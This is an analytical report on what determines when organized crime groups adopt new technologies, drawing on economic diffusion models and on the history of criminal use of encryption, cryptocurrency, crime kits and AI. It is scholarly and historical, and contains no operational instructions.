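# What determines when organized crime adopts a new technology

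## Who adopts, and what counts as adoption

Organized crime is serious crime that lasting groups commit for profit, such as drug trafficking, extortion, large-scale fraud and people smuggling. These groups have long used the technology of their day. McQuade notes in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security* that the American press and public thought of organized crime as a local matter until the car and the long-distance telephone became common. But criminals have started using some inventions within weeks of release and left others alone for decades. The reasons matter to anyone deciding when to release a powerful tool to the public.

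Criminologists and economists have the most evidence on four technologies: encrypted communication, cryptocurrency, crime kits for sale or rent, and automation. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, has been a fifth case since 2022. Comparing these cases takes care, because journalists and officials often write that "criminals" are using a technology when they mean very different people, some of whom have tried it only once.

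### Three populations

An organized crime group is a lasting group that commits serious crime for profit, such as a mafia or a trafficking network. Whether a ransomware gang, which locks a victim's computers and demands payment, qualifies depends on the definition. Some criminologists, whose work Di Nicola (2022) reviews in *Towards digital organized crime and digital sociology of organized crime*, also require violence, corruption and the ability to infiltrate the legal economy, and they conclude that online groups don't qualify. Di Nicola objects that many stable offline groups lack those features too, and that a definition centred on criminal enterprise or criminal networks might include online groups. The broader definition seems better for studying technology, because the narrow one would exclude groups that depend on new tools for their income.

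The cybercrime underground is the set of open forums, chat channels and markets where mostly low- and mid-level online offenders meet and trade. One of its founding moments came in 2001, when 150 leading Russian-speaking cybercriminals met in Odessa to launch CarderPlanet, a forum for trading stolen card data (Lusthaus 2024, *Reconsidering Crime and Technology*). Most activity in the underground is now more modest. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas 2026) describes people running spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, some of whom make a few hundred dollars a week. Few write their own attack tools, since ready-made scripts and templates circulate freely.

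Specialist suppliers build or run a tool and sell it to criminals without committing the final crime. Encrochat, for example, sold encrypted phones that became popular with European drug traffickers. Hughes and colleagues note that independent producers, not established crime groups, developed Encrochat and its successors, mostly by repurposing existing technology. A trafficking group can therefore depend heavily on a technology that none of its members understands. Suppliers need not be technical. *Next Generation Organised Crime* (Bastrup-Birk, Frinking and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Dutch police, describes groups handing their accounting, logistics and security to outside specialists who serve many clients. One such specialist, the money launderer Altaf Khanani, moved funds for drug traffickers and terrorist organizations and charged about 3%.

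These populations overlap. Phishing offenders in Amsterdam, who tricked people into giving up their bank details, often recruited one another through local offline ties, according to research that Lusthaus reviews. In one of the Dutch police cases that Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Money talks*, a group hacked a port terminal's network to manipulate the handling of incoming containers. To account for such mixtures, Di Nicola proposes a spectrum of digital organized crimes, ranging from crimes with no digital contact at all to those that could not exist without computers, such as spreading malicious software. In between are older crimes that the internet has enlarged, above all fraud, and offline trades such as smuggling in which computers play only a supporting part.

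Lusthaus doubts that crimes that need computers can be clearly separated in practice from crimes that computers merely enlarge. A gang that infects computers with banking malware still needs people to receive the stolen money and turn it into cash. This is a strong objection to classifying whole groups, but a weaker one to placing individual tasks on the spectrum, because a single group may move its drugs in a van, talk over encrypted phones and pay a hacker for access to a port.

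Most of the good data concern the cybercrime underground, because researchers can read its forums and chats. The CrimeBB archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which Hughes and colleagues used, holds more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. The Dutch Organized Crime Monitor, an unusually rich source on organized crime groups, had reached 180 cases after five rounds of collection. This report is about groups like those in the Monitor, and findings from the forums do not necessarily apply to them. Hughes and colleagues expressly exclude such groups. They also found that forum members discussed deepfakes (AI-made fake video or audio) in commercial fraud mostly on the basis of news stories, while companies and police reported encountering actual cases. They guess that more professional operations do this work out of sight. A lack of forum discussion is therefore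 weak evidence about organized crime groups, though it is stronger where those groups buy from suppliers who also advertise on the forums.

### From first use to diffusion

A technology becomes available when it is invented, and its first criminal use comes when an offender tries it. Adoption means that a group uses the technology regularly in its business. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population of possible users, and the adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its regular criminal use.

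McQuade describes a related sequence from the perspective of the police. A "new" crime uses technology in a radically different way, and neither investigators nor the law are ready for it. As other criminals copy it, it becomes an "adaptive" crime, which people recognize but do not yet understand well, and eventually an "ordinary" one with its own statutes and police statistics. McQuade's lag is the authorities' delay in responding, not the adoption lag. McQuade also says that criminals who have found a method that works are disinclined to change it, which helps explain why first use so often does not lead to wider adoption.

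Online drug dealers seem to have adopted cryptocurrency years before many offline traffickers did. Bitcoin began running in 2009, and by 2011 customers of the online drug market Silk Road were paying with it. Kruisbergen and colleagues examined 30 large Dutch investigations, selected around 2014 and 2015, of which 23 concerned traditional organized crime with no strong computer element. Only the other seven seemed to involve cryptocurrency, and even there offenders changed at least part of their digital money into cash. Bastrup-Birk and colleagues report that by the end of 2022 Australia's financial intelligence agency was calling cryptocurrencies "a standard part of the money-laundering toolkit", although they add that criminals still prefer cash. The lag was therefore about two years for online drug dealers and probably closer to ten for many offline traffickers. Thirty cases from one country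 are too few to date the change precisely, but they show that a single adoption lag for all organized crime would mean little.

Talk about a technology also has to be distinguished from its use. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussion on the dark web forum Dread, divides the business of fraud into six stages and tracks mentions of AI in each. In the stages concerned with capability and technique, members were already using AI vocabulary before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the two late stages, execution and extraction, the first mentions came 18 and 27 months after that release, and AI figured in only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events. Even those 8 are forum posts, which don't prove that a fraud took place.

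A drop in discussion of a technology does not mean that people have stopped using it. Hughes and colleagues saw threads on automated article writing peak early and then decline steadily. They suspect the method had begun to work, so members had less to ask each other.

### The technologies

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. Neither the company that carries the message nor police wiretapping the connection can read it. Investigators instead need access to a phone, the service's own systems or someone in the conversation. Ordinary apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages this way by default, so using the technology no longer makes someone stand out.

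A cryptocurrency is digital money that works without a bank. A network of computers keeps Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, which lists every payment. Users hold their money at addresses, which are strings of characters. Anyone can follow the payments, but the ledger alone does not reveal who owns an address.

A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. The controller can use the machines to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. The largest botnets have included more than a million machines, according to work that Di Nicola cites, and one person may run an entire botnet. Some criminologists would count that lone operator as organized crime, stretching the usual definitions to account for automation.

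A crime-as-a-service kit is a ready-made criminal tool that a supplier sells or rents, often with instructions and customer support. A phishing kit, for example, may contain copies of bank login pages and a control panel for collecting what victims type. The buyer can use the kit without knowing how it works, but needs some reason to trust the seller.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify. Companies keep closed models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, log what customers do and ban accounts. A company cannot do this with a model people have downloaded, and it cannot recall the model. Hughes and colleagues sorted forum threads with an open-weight model on their own hardware so that sensitive data never left their control. A criminal who runs such a model on their own hardware gets the same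 privacy.

### Where the evidence comes from

Police case files are the best source on organized crime groups, because they contain wiretaps, interrogations and financial records that no outsider could collect. But Kruisbergen and colleagues consider a random sample inconceivable in this field, since police priorities decide which groups have a file. They chose varied, information-rich cases that were already closed, so their evidence was a few years old when published. Using only closed cases also underrepresents cybercrime, where suspects often live abroad and the authorities may prefer to disrupt an operation rather than prosecute.

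Court and wiretap statistics cover more cases in less detail. Courts usually record the offence but seldom the tool used to commit it. The US federal courts publish yearly counts of authorized wiretaps, including those in which officers encountered encryption. A low encryption count could mean that few suspects encrypt, or that investigators have stopped applying for wiretaps on conversations they expect to be unreadable.

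For online markets, researchers write programs that copy ("scrape") the public pages. The data have gaps wherever a site blocked the program or shut down. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022), which covers 2014 and 2015, lacks several of the biggest markets, including the first Silk Road. It also warns that a listing may never have led to a sale. To address this, researchers commonly count buyer reviews as a stand-in for purchases. In *Measurement by Proxy*, Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022) checked that method against the internal database of one market, Hansa, which police had seized. They mostly advise improving coverage by scraping often and, where a site makes that difficult, collecting the most popular listings first.

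A blockchain ledger records every payment made on it, but not the names of the people involved. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), a study of 31 markets, used an algorithm to work out which Bitcoin addresses belonged to which market. If the algorithm misses an address, the total omits that address's money, and if it assigns one wrongly, lawful trade can be counted as crime. The ledger also leaves out cash, so it cannot show what share of a group's money ever moved through cryptocurrency.

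Forum archives contain what people chose to post where strangers could read it. Members have reasons to boast, and successful ones have reasons to keep quiet. Some conversation has probably moved to private groups and other platforms. Hughes and colleagues concede all this, but argue that if a new tool worked, someone would sell it or offer help with it, and the trade would appear on the forums. This is a decent argument for tools that spread by sale, but a weaker one for tools that a closed group builds and keeps.

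How researchers search an archive also affects which uses of a technology they find. Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out threads on AI-assisted coding from 97,895 that mentioned AI-related terms. It discarded 97.3% of them and kept 2,603, which were longer and more detailed than the rest. The researchers say these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because random samples showed that other uses of AI, absent from the selected threads, were far more common. Researchers who search only for striking uses of a technology will overrate them.

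Security and AI companies see attacks and misuse that nobody else can, but they rarely share the underlying data, and firms that sell protection benefit when a threat looks large. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's business school whose subtitle put the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI at 80%. Two of its four authors worked for a security company, Safe Security. The school withdrew the paper after outside experts objected that it offered no proof, as TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward*. MIT announced a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

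The usual problem with company reports is that a firm describes one vivid case and readers take it for adoption, when it shows only that someone tried the technology. AI companies also cannot see how people use models that run on private computers, because they can monitor only the accounts on their own services.

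## The adoption decision: gains, costs and risks

Online drug dealers started using Bitcoin years before offline traffickers did, though it was available to both from 2009. Economists explain such gaps by what each group stood to gain and lose. Criminologists and sociologists put more weight on whom offenders know, what they admire and what they are used to. These explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit, but each implies something about the timing of adoption that the others do not.

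### The choice to offend

The economic account starts with the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources in another way. Expected utility is roughly the satisfaction an offence brings on average, once the chance of punishment is counted in:

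EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is a function that turns money into satisfaction. In this model, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker therefore saw no need for special theories of crime such as anomie (the breakdown of shared norms) and differential association (learning crime from people who approve of it). He also did not assume that offenders have perfect knowledge or can calculate very quickly.

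The formula also covers attitudes to risk. A 10% chance of losing 100,000 euros and a 20% chance of losing 50,000 both cost 10,000 on average, but someone who dislikes risk will be deterred more by the first, and someone who enjoys risk more by the second. Judges had long believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and estimates for seven serious crimes across American states supported this. Becker inferred that offenders, on balance, like risk. Those estimates are shaky, though, because the conviction rate is convictions divided by offences, so errors in counting offences can by themselves make high crime rates appear alongside low conviction rates.

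Becker was writing about police budgets and sentencing, but a tool can change any term in his formula. An encrypted phone lowers p, the chance of conviction. Moving money beyond the reach of a confiscation order lowers f, the punishment, and a phishing kit raises Y, the income from the crime. If offenders like risk, they should pay more for a tool that cuts the chance of conviction than for one that cuts the punishment by the same proportion.

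### A formula for one group

For a group deciding about a technology, the comparison comes down to five quantities. It should adopt if

added revenue + expected losses avoided > price + learning cost + added risk.

The expected losses avoided are the fall in the probability of a loss multiplied by the size of the loss. The learning cost is the members' time, valued at what they could otherwise earn. Added risk is the expected cost of any new danger the technology brings, such as a dishonest seller or a device that draws police attention to its owner. The formula ignores attitudes to risk, so it treats an expected loss of one euro the same as a certain loss of one euro.

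In an example with invented figures, a trafficking group of ten stands to lose 1 million euros if the police read its messages. Ten secure phones at 250 euros a month each cost 30,000 euros a year and cut the yearly chance of the loss by five percentage points. That reduction has an expected value of 50,000 euros a year, so the group buys the phones for an expected net gain of 20,000 euros.

A free encryption program would protect the group equally well, but only if all ten members used it correctly. Each member needs 40 hours to learn it, so at 50 euros an hour the training costs 20,000 euros. If each has a 90% chance of using it correctly and their mistakes are independent, all ten get it right about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and the expected gain falls from 50,000 euros to about 17,400. That is less than the training cost, so the group refuses the free program, although it was willing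 to pay 30,000 euros for the phones.

A gang of three with only 50,000 euros at stake also refuses the phones, because they would cost it 9,000 euros a year and save it 2,500.

The group only narrowly refuses the free program, and would accept it if training took 34 hours instead of 40. Members also learn the program once and benefit for as long as they stay, so a group that plans two years ahead would gain about 15,000 euros from it. But the group would gain 40,000 euros from the phones over the same two years, and the phones are the better choice over any period. A group's decision depends on how a technology compares with its best alternative, so it can prefer an expensive tool to a free one for years.

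The phones' advantage is also fragile. The police might get inside the supplier's network, as they did with Encrochat's. If that risk added two percentage points to the chance of the million-euro loss, the 20,000-euro surplus would be gone.

### Why some groups adopt years before others

The economist Paul David applied this kind of calculation to a whole population of farmers in a 1966 study of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. He later looked back on that work in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003). The reaper saved labour, but it cost the same whether a farmer had ten acres of wheat or a hundred, and farmers could not easily rent one. Buying one therefore made sense only above a break-even acreage, which depended on the machine's price relative to harvest wages. Farmers with less wheat who knew about the reaper still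 had no reason to buy one until it became cheaper relative to wages and Cyrus McCormick's 1834 design improved, as it had by his 1845 patent.

David assumed that every farmer knew about the reaper and chose correctly at every moment. Adoption still took decades because farms differed in size and the size at which a reaper broke even fell slowly.

The decision to buy secure phones has the same structure. At 250 euros a month, each phone costs 3,000 euros a year and removes 5% of a member's share of the possible loss, so a group breaks even when it has 60,000 euros at stake per member. The ten-person group has 100,000 euros at stake per member and would gain from buying the phones, while the gang of three has about 17,000 and would lose. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the price halves every year and that half of all groups have more than 15,000 euros at stake per member, with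 a few large groups far above that.

| Year | Price per phone per month | Break-even stake per member | Share of groups that buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €250 | €60,000 | 6% |
| 1 | €125 | €30,000 | 20% |
| 2 | €62.50 | €15,000 | 50% |
| 3 | €31.25 | €7,500 | 80% |
| 4 | €15.63 | €3,750 | 94% |

The price falls by the same proportion each year, but adoption follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up in the middle, where most groups are, and slows again at the end. The gang of three adopts in year 2, when the price has fallen below about 69 euros a month.

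In David's algebra, the table is a case in which the break-even point falls at a constant rate λ and the sizes of users follow a bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) whose tightness is γ. The share of adopters D at time t then satisfies

ln[D / (1 − D)] = constant + γλt

which is the logistic curve, the standard S-curve of diffusion research. Its steepness is γλ, so a steep curve may mean that the technology is getting cheaper quickly, or only that its users are very alike. David stressed that it reveals nothing about how profitable the technology is for them.

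Packaging can lower the same threshold much faster. Prices usually fall gradually as producers gain experience and compete, but a supplier who turns a difficult program into a ready-to-use product removes most of the learning cost, and most of the chance of using it wrongly, for every buyer on the day of release. If such a product cut the break-even stake in the table from 30,000 euros to 7,500 at once, adoption would jump from 20% to 80%. In practice the rise would be less abrupt, since buyers still have to hear about the product and trust its seller. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, describes the same effect on entry into cybercrime, where newcomers can buy the capabilities they lack.

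Renting can remove the threshold altogether for small users. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode 1995) examined records of early reaper buyers and found a surprisingly large number of small farms among them. Small farmers could spread the cost of a machine over their neighbours' fields through local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services. This seriously weakens David's account of the reaper but is less of a problem for the general idea, because the threshold still applies to the total amount of work available for the machine. A small gang can likewise use a tool it could never afford to build, provided someone will rent it out. Whether it rents, buys or builds then depends on how difficult it is to deal with suppliers it cannot sue, a question for transaction cost economics.

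### Where suppliers go first

Neither the reaper model nor the phone example explains why a product reaches some users before others. The economist Zvi Griliches studied this question using hybrid corn, seed from crossed strains that yields more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted an S-curve to the seed's spread in each American state and district and compared the curves' starting dates, slopes and eventual ceilings.

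When farmers began using hybrid corn depended on the seed companies. Breeders had to develop a separate variety for each locality, and companies began where they expected the most profit. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reported that parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. The decisive breeding work had been done in Connecticut, but the companies went first to the Corn Belt, where the customers were. Alabama's farmers started later because nobody was yet selling them a good hybrid, not because they were backward.

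Once hybrid seed was on sale, its spread depended on how much farmers could profit from it. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so farmers whose yields were already high gained more bushels per acre and switched faster. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic, adoption levelled off at 30 to 60% of the acreage because many of the remaining fields would have lost money with hybrid seed.

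When a criminal tool has to be adapted to its targets, how soon a group adopts it probably depends partly on suppliers. A supplier of phishing kits has good reason to copy the login pages of the largest banks first, so a gang whose victims use a small regional bank may wait years for a kit, however much it would gain from one. A group that adopts late may therefore lack a supplier rather than skill or ambition.

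Profit may not fully explain adoption, even for corn. Sutch argues in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led later adopters to switch, and that better varieties then kept adoption going. If so, a shock that hurts users of the old method can start adoption sooner than a gradual improvement in the new one.

### Other routes to the same curve

An S-curve does not show that costs drove adoption. In the 1960s the economist Edwin Mansfield proposed that adoption is limited by how fast information spreads, with people adopting after they meet someone who already has. If P is the share of adopters, the chance that a random meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). Adoption grows at a rate proportional to the same quantity, which also produces a logistic curve. As David pointed out, a researcher who has only the total number of adopters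 over time cannot tell Mansfield's process from a falling threshold.

Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, worked out the "footprint" that different social processes leave on the adoption curve. In contagion, people adopt after contact with a user. Under a social threshold, they adopt when enough of their group has, and in social learning, they wait until the experience of earlier adopters convinces them. In Young's earlier model, in *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* (2005), the evidence each person needs depends on their prior beliefs, so sceptics hold out even when they have long known about a product. Young (2009) also warned that the shape of a curve is no substitute for data on individuals, which is a severe limitation for crime, where even the totals are usually guesses.

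### What a potential user can see

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard work on the subject, the sociologist Everett Rogers identified five qualities that speed or slow adoption: relative advantage over existing methods, compatibility with the user's needs and values, complexity, trialability (how easily one can experiment) and observability (how visible the results are to others). Rogers was interested in how potential users perceive these qualities, which may differ from the facts. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, apply the five qualities to forum conversations about AI and note that criminologists have seldom used them.

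Relative advantage and complexity are already in the formula, as gains and learning cost. Trialability and observability also matter because they determine how easily a group can find out whether a gain is real. Almost all Iowa farmers who adopted hybrid seed first planted it on a small part of the farm and watched it grow. A fraudster can similarly test a new spam template on a small batch of messages. A trafficker cannot test a secure phone this way, because its benefit is an arrest that does not happen, while its failures become known in court. Tools that raise revenue should therefore spread faster than tools that reduce risk, even where the expected gain is equal.

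Rogers also divided each user's decision into stages: learning of the innovation, forming an opinion of it, deciding after a trial, putting it to use, and then confirming or reversing the choice. Offenders can drop out at any stage, which is one reason tools are discussed much more than they are used. Rogers's better-known labels, from "innovators" (the first 2.5% to adopt) to "laggards" (the last 16%), are less useful here because they sort people by when they adopted and don't explain why.

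### Cybercrime as a start-up

A tool can pass every test so far and still be of little use, because the crime it serves needs other things too. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) study whole types of cybercrime as if they were new businesses. They ask six questions about each: what preconditions let it start, what barriers keep newcomers out, how it can scale up, what bottlenecks hold it back, why defenders are weak, and at what point it saturates.

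According to the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a malware gang, unlike an ordinary entrepreneur, cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new tools out of its profits, like "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang may therefore turn down a tool that would pay for itself in a year because it does not have the money today, and prefer one it can rent by the month. This matters less to an established trafficking group, which often has more cash than it can safely spend.

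The same post gives ransomware as an example of a crime with the capacity to grow into a real problem. The six questions fit its history well:

- **Preconditions.** Ransomware needs victims with valuable files on their computers, encryption they cannot break, and a way for a distant stranger to collect the money. An early version arrived on floppy disks in 1989 and told victims to post their payment to Panama. It did not found an industry.
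- **Barriers to entry.** Offenders had to write malware that encrypted files without mistakes, and then get it onto other people's machines.
- **Pathways to scale.** Gangs leased their malware to affiliates, who carried out the break-ins for a share of the ransom. They also moved from home users to companies, which could pay far more.
- **Bottlenecks.** Skilled intruders are scarce, a large victim can take days of negotiation, and someone has to launder the proceeds.
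- **Weak defenders.** Many companies neglected their backups. A company that pays to get its files back may be acting sensibly for itself while funding the next attack, and the police often cannot reach gangs abroad.
- **Saturation.** Growth should slow as the richest targets improve their backups and more gangs compete for the rest.

A crime that needs several things at once becomes practical only when the last of them arrives. Ransomware needs encryption and malicious software, which were both available in the 1990s, but it also needs a convenient way to collect large ransoms across borders, which came only with cryptocurrency. Cheaper software in 1995 would therefore have made very little difference.

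### Bad information, habit and imitation

Critics of the economic account most often object that nobody makes such calculations. Experiments on choice under risk regularly contradict expected utility theory. The ten-person group also would not know that its phones cut the risk by five points. Its members would be relying on rumour and the seller's word, and if the cut were only three points, the purchase would just break even.

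David describes a process in which firms with lower costs earn more, invest more and outgrow their rivals. A better method can therefore spread without any firm comparing it with the old one. Crime could work the same way if the police arrest careless groups and leave careful ones in business. But this selection may be weak, because many criminal groups are small and short-lived, and their survival probably depends a good deal on luck.

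McQuade observes that criminals seldom change a method that works, but good evidence from attack code, the programs that exploit flaws in software, suggests that habit alone does not explain this. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, examined records of attacks on more than a million computers and found that, for each software version, a single flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks. An exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it. The pace of replacement depended on how often victims updated their software, not on time or on how well known a flaw was, and habit alone would not produce that link. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, give the economic reason. Developing an exploit has a large fixed cost, so an attacker does better to put it off while the old one still works on enough victims.

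The subcultural account treats crime as a source of excitement and status for bored and alienated people. In this account, hackers are drawn to skilled and daring work. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, accept the account's importance but argue that the underground economy has become industrialized, with shared infrastructure that somebody has to maintain. Love of skill may therefore explain who first tries a tool better than who is still running it two years later.

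There is evidence for imitation, but it is ambiguous. Dupont and colleagues cite a study of illegal music downloading among university students in which personal contacts had influenced 80% of those who took it up. A friend may have made downloading seem normal, but may also have made it easier to learn by showing the student which program to use.

Griliches had the same argument with rural sociologists, who thought farmers' beliefs and social ties explained the adoption of hybrid corn better than profit did. He replied that these influences affect which individuals adopt first but tend to cancel out in comparisons of whole regions. He also called the choice between profit and sociology a "false dichotomy", since beliefs and contacts affect how profitable a new seed seems. David saw that if every influence counts as part of profitability, no evidence can count against the theory. The formula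 can be misused in the same way unless someone estimates the costs before seeing who adopts.

Each account can still be tested by a pattern that the others give no reason to expect:

| Account | Distinctive pattern |
|---|---|
| Cost threshold | Groups that know a tool well refuse it, then adopt soon after its price or difficulty falls, those with most at stake first |
| Contagion | Adoption follows contact with users, although the tool's price and quality have not changed |
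| Social learning | Groups that could afford the tool wait for others' results, and a public failure stops them |
| Imitation | Groups copy their peers whether or not the tool worked for those peers |
| Selection | Adoption rises although no group changes its methods, because non-users disappear |
| Habit | Groups keep the old method after it has stopped paying |
| Subculture | Offenders take up impressive tools that lose money and neglect dull ones that earn it |
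| Start-up framework | A cheaper tool changes nothing while another necessary input is missing |

Offline traffickers were slow to adopt Bitcoin, and the possible reasons are hard to separate. The press had made Bitcoin famous by the time of the Dutch investigations of 2014 and 2015, so ignorance is a poor explanation. A trafficker whose customers paid in banknotes gained little from it, which fits the threshold account. But a trafficker who preferred cash out of habit would have behaved the same way, and distinguishing the two explanations would require records of one group before and after its costs changed.

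## Skill and packaging: how criminals took up encryption

Strong encryption has been free to anyone with a computer since 1991. Drug traffickers had good reason to use it, because wiretaps were helping to send many of them to prison, but few seem to have done so for more than fifteen years. Tens of thousands then began paying over a thousand euros every six months for phones that offered much the same protection. Since about 2016, most smartphone owners, criminals included, have had end-to-end encryption by default.

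Over those years, the main change in encryption was how much a user had to know and do. The protection itself changed much less, since the police could seldom break a properly encrypted message at any point. Encryption is therefore a better test of the learning-effort term in the adoption formula than Bitcoin, whose price, legal standing and acceptance all changed while criminals were taking it up.

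### Free software that few people could use

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email and files. PGP gives each user two linked keys. The sender locks a message with the recipient's public key, which anyone may see, and only the recipient's private key can unlock it. Both people must first install the program and create their keys. The sender must also get the recipient's public key and check that it is not an impostor's, and the recipient has to protect the private key and remember its passphrase.

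Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested how well people managed all this in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999). They chose PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the standards of the time. Their twelve participants were experienced email users with at least some college education, but none could explain beforehand how public and private keys differ. Each played a political campaign volunteer who had 90 minutes to email secret plans to the rest of the team, signed and encrypted. Only four succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted by mistake, and one of them apparently believed that the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted messages with their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't read them.

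A success rate of four in twelve would be of little use to a trafficking group. In a group of twelve, only 6 of the 66 possible pairs of members, about 9%, could talk securely. The group in the invented phone example refused free software that gave its members a much better chance of talking securely.

Whitten and Tygar's sample was small, and the participants had nobody to teach them, but people still had trouble with PGP years later. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015), Scott Ruoti and colleagues gave ten pairs of people a modern PGP tool for webmail, and only one pair exchanged encrypted email within an hour.

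Some criminals got past the difficulty of using encryption by hiring an expert or learning it themselves. Joaquín Guzmán, the head of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, hired a Colombian engineer, Christian Rodriguez, who built the cartel a private encrypted phone network in about 2008. FBI agents later recruited Rodriguez, who helped them record Guzmán's calls, and prosecutors played the recordings at Guzmán's trial in 2019. Drug sellers on the dark web learned to use the encryption program PGP themselves. Kyle Soska and Nicolas Christin, who followed dark web markets from 2013 to 2015, found that a large majority of sellers came to list a PGP key. These sellers had much to gain from encryption because customers had to send them home addresses through a site that the police might seize. Learning PGP took them fairly little extra effort because they already did business at a computer.

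Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, and William Baugh, a former senior FBI official, expected criminals' use of encryption to spread quickly. In *Encryption and Evolving Technologies* (1997), a study of organized crime and terrorism, they estimated that at least 500 criminal cases worldwide had involved encryption, and that the number was growing by 50 to 100% a year. At 50% a year, 500 cases would have grown to about 29,000 by 2007.

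Nobody counts such cases worldwide, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes yearly figures for American wiretaps. Since its *Wiretap Report 2000*, it has had to state in how many wiretaps investigators encountered encryption and whether it kept them from reading the messages. They encountered it in 22 wiretaps in 2000, 16 in each of the next two years, one in 2003, two in 2004, 13 in 2005 and two in 2008. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2007) noted in a mailing-list message, *wiretaps and encryption*, that there had been none in 2006, and recalled the warnings of the 1990s that encryption would make wiretaps impossible. Greenberg (2010) reported a single case for 2009. The privacy group EPIC found six among 3,194 wiretaps in 2010 (*Court Approved Wiretaps Reach a New All-Time High*, 2011).

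The news article *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time* gives a total of 109 wiretaps that encountered encryption from 2000 to 2011, including 18 that prosecutors reported late. That total leaves 12 for 2007 and 2011 together. Investigators got the messages in all 109. If the number of cases had grown by 50% a year from 22 in 2000, there would have been about 850 in 2009 instead of one.

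This is not quite a fair test of Denning and Baugh, because they also counted encrypted files on seized computers, which wiretaps cannot reveal. But their later figures supported the same conclusion. In 1999 they reported that FBI examiners had found encryption in 12 of 299 computer examinations, about 4%, compared with an estimated 5 to 6% in 1996. One explanation they offered was that computers had become easy enough to use that criminals who did not know how to encrypt anything were using them.

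Despite the low counts, virtually every mobile call was already encrypted against eavesdroppers listening over the air, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze noted when commenting on the 2010 figures. The phone company could still decrypt the calls, so a wiretap at the company worked as before. Encryption became a problem for the police only when they could no longer go to a company that held the keys.

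### Phones with the work already done

Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, began selling modified BlackBerry phones in 2008. Its technicians disabled the camera, microphone, location tracking and ordinary web browsing, and installed encrypted email based on PGP. Customers did not have to create encryption keys or know what they were. An existing customer had to vouch for each new one, and the company could wipe a phone remotely if the police seized it.

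Other suppliers followed, including Encrochat, which sold Android phones with self-deleting messages and a code that erased everything on the phone, and ran a 24-hour help desk. These suppliers developed little of the technology themselves. They added setup, support and a way to reach customers who do not buy from shops.

| Network | Price for six months | Reported size | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure | $2,000–3,000 | 10,000–20,000 phones | US prosecutors charged its chief executive in 2018 |
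| Encrochat | €1,500, plus about €1,000 for the phone | 60,000 users | Police read its messages from April to June 2020 |
| Sky ECC | $1,200–2,000 | 170,000 users | Police read its messages and raided users in March 2021 |
| Anom | roughly $1,000–2,000, depending on the country | 12,000 phones | The FBI, which had run it since 2018, closed it in June 2021 |

The figures come from police and prosecutors, who had reasons to make the networks look large and wholly criminal. Sky Global, the company behind Sky ECC, denied that it served criminals, and some of its 170,000 users surely were not criminals. Even so, police found large numbers of drug traffickers on all four networks, and an ordinary customer would have had little reason to pay 3,000 euros a year for a phone that could not make normal calls.

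Resellers carried the phones from supplier to user. Buyers often met the reseller in person and paid in cash. A reseller who already knew the local traffickers could vouch for the product and for its users, and earned money on every subscription.

The phones usually worked only with others on the same network, so people who did business with an owner were under pressure to buy one. If an importer would discuss deliveries only over Encrochat, each of the importer's customers had to buy a phone or lose the supply. Each new buyer made the phones more useful to the rest, which economists call a network effect. This effect held back PGP, since the few people who could use it had few people to write to, but it helped the packaged phones because a whole group could buy them together and start using them the same day. The Australian police later said that Hakan Ayik, a fugitive trafficker, had unwittingly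 helped them by recommending Anom to associates.

### How the police got in, and where the users went

A packaged phone spares its user the work of managing keys by leaving it to the supplier, which gives police a single target. In 2016, Dutch police targeted Ennetcom, which supplied encrypted BlackBerrys to about 19,000 users. The company kept decryption keys on its own servers in Canada. Canadian police copied the servers for Dutch investigators, who could then read 3.6 million messages.

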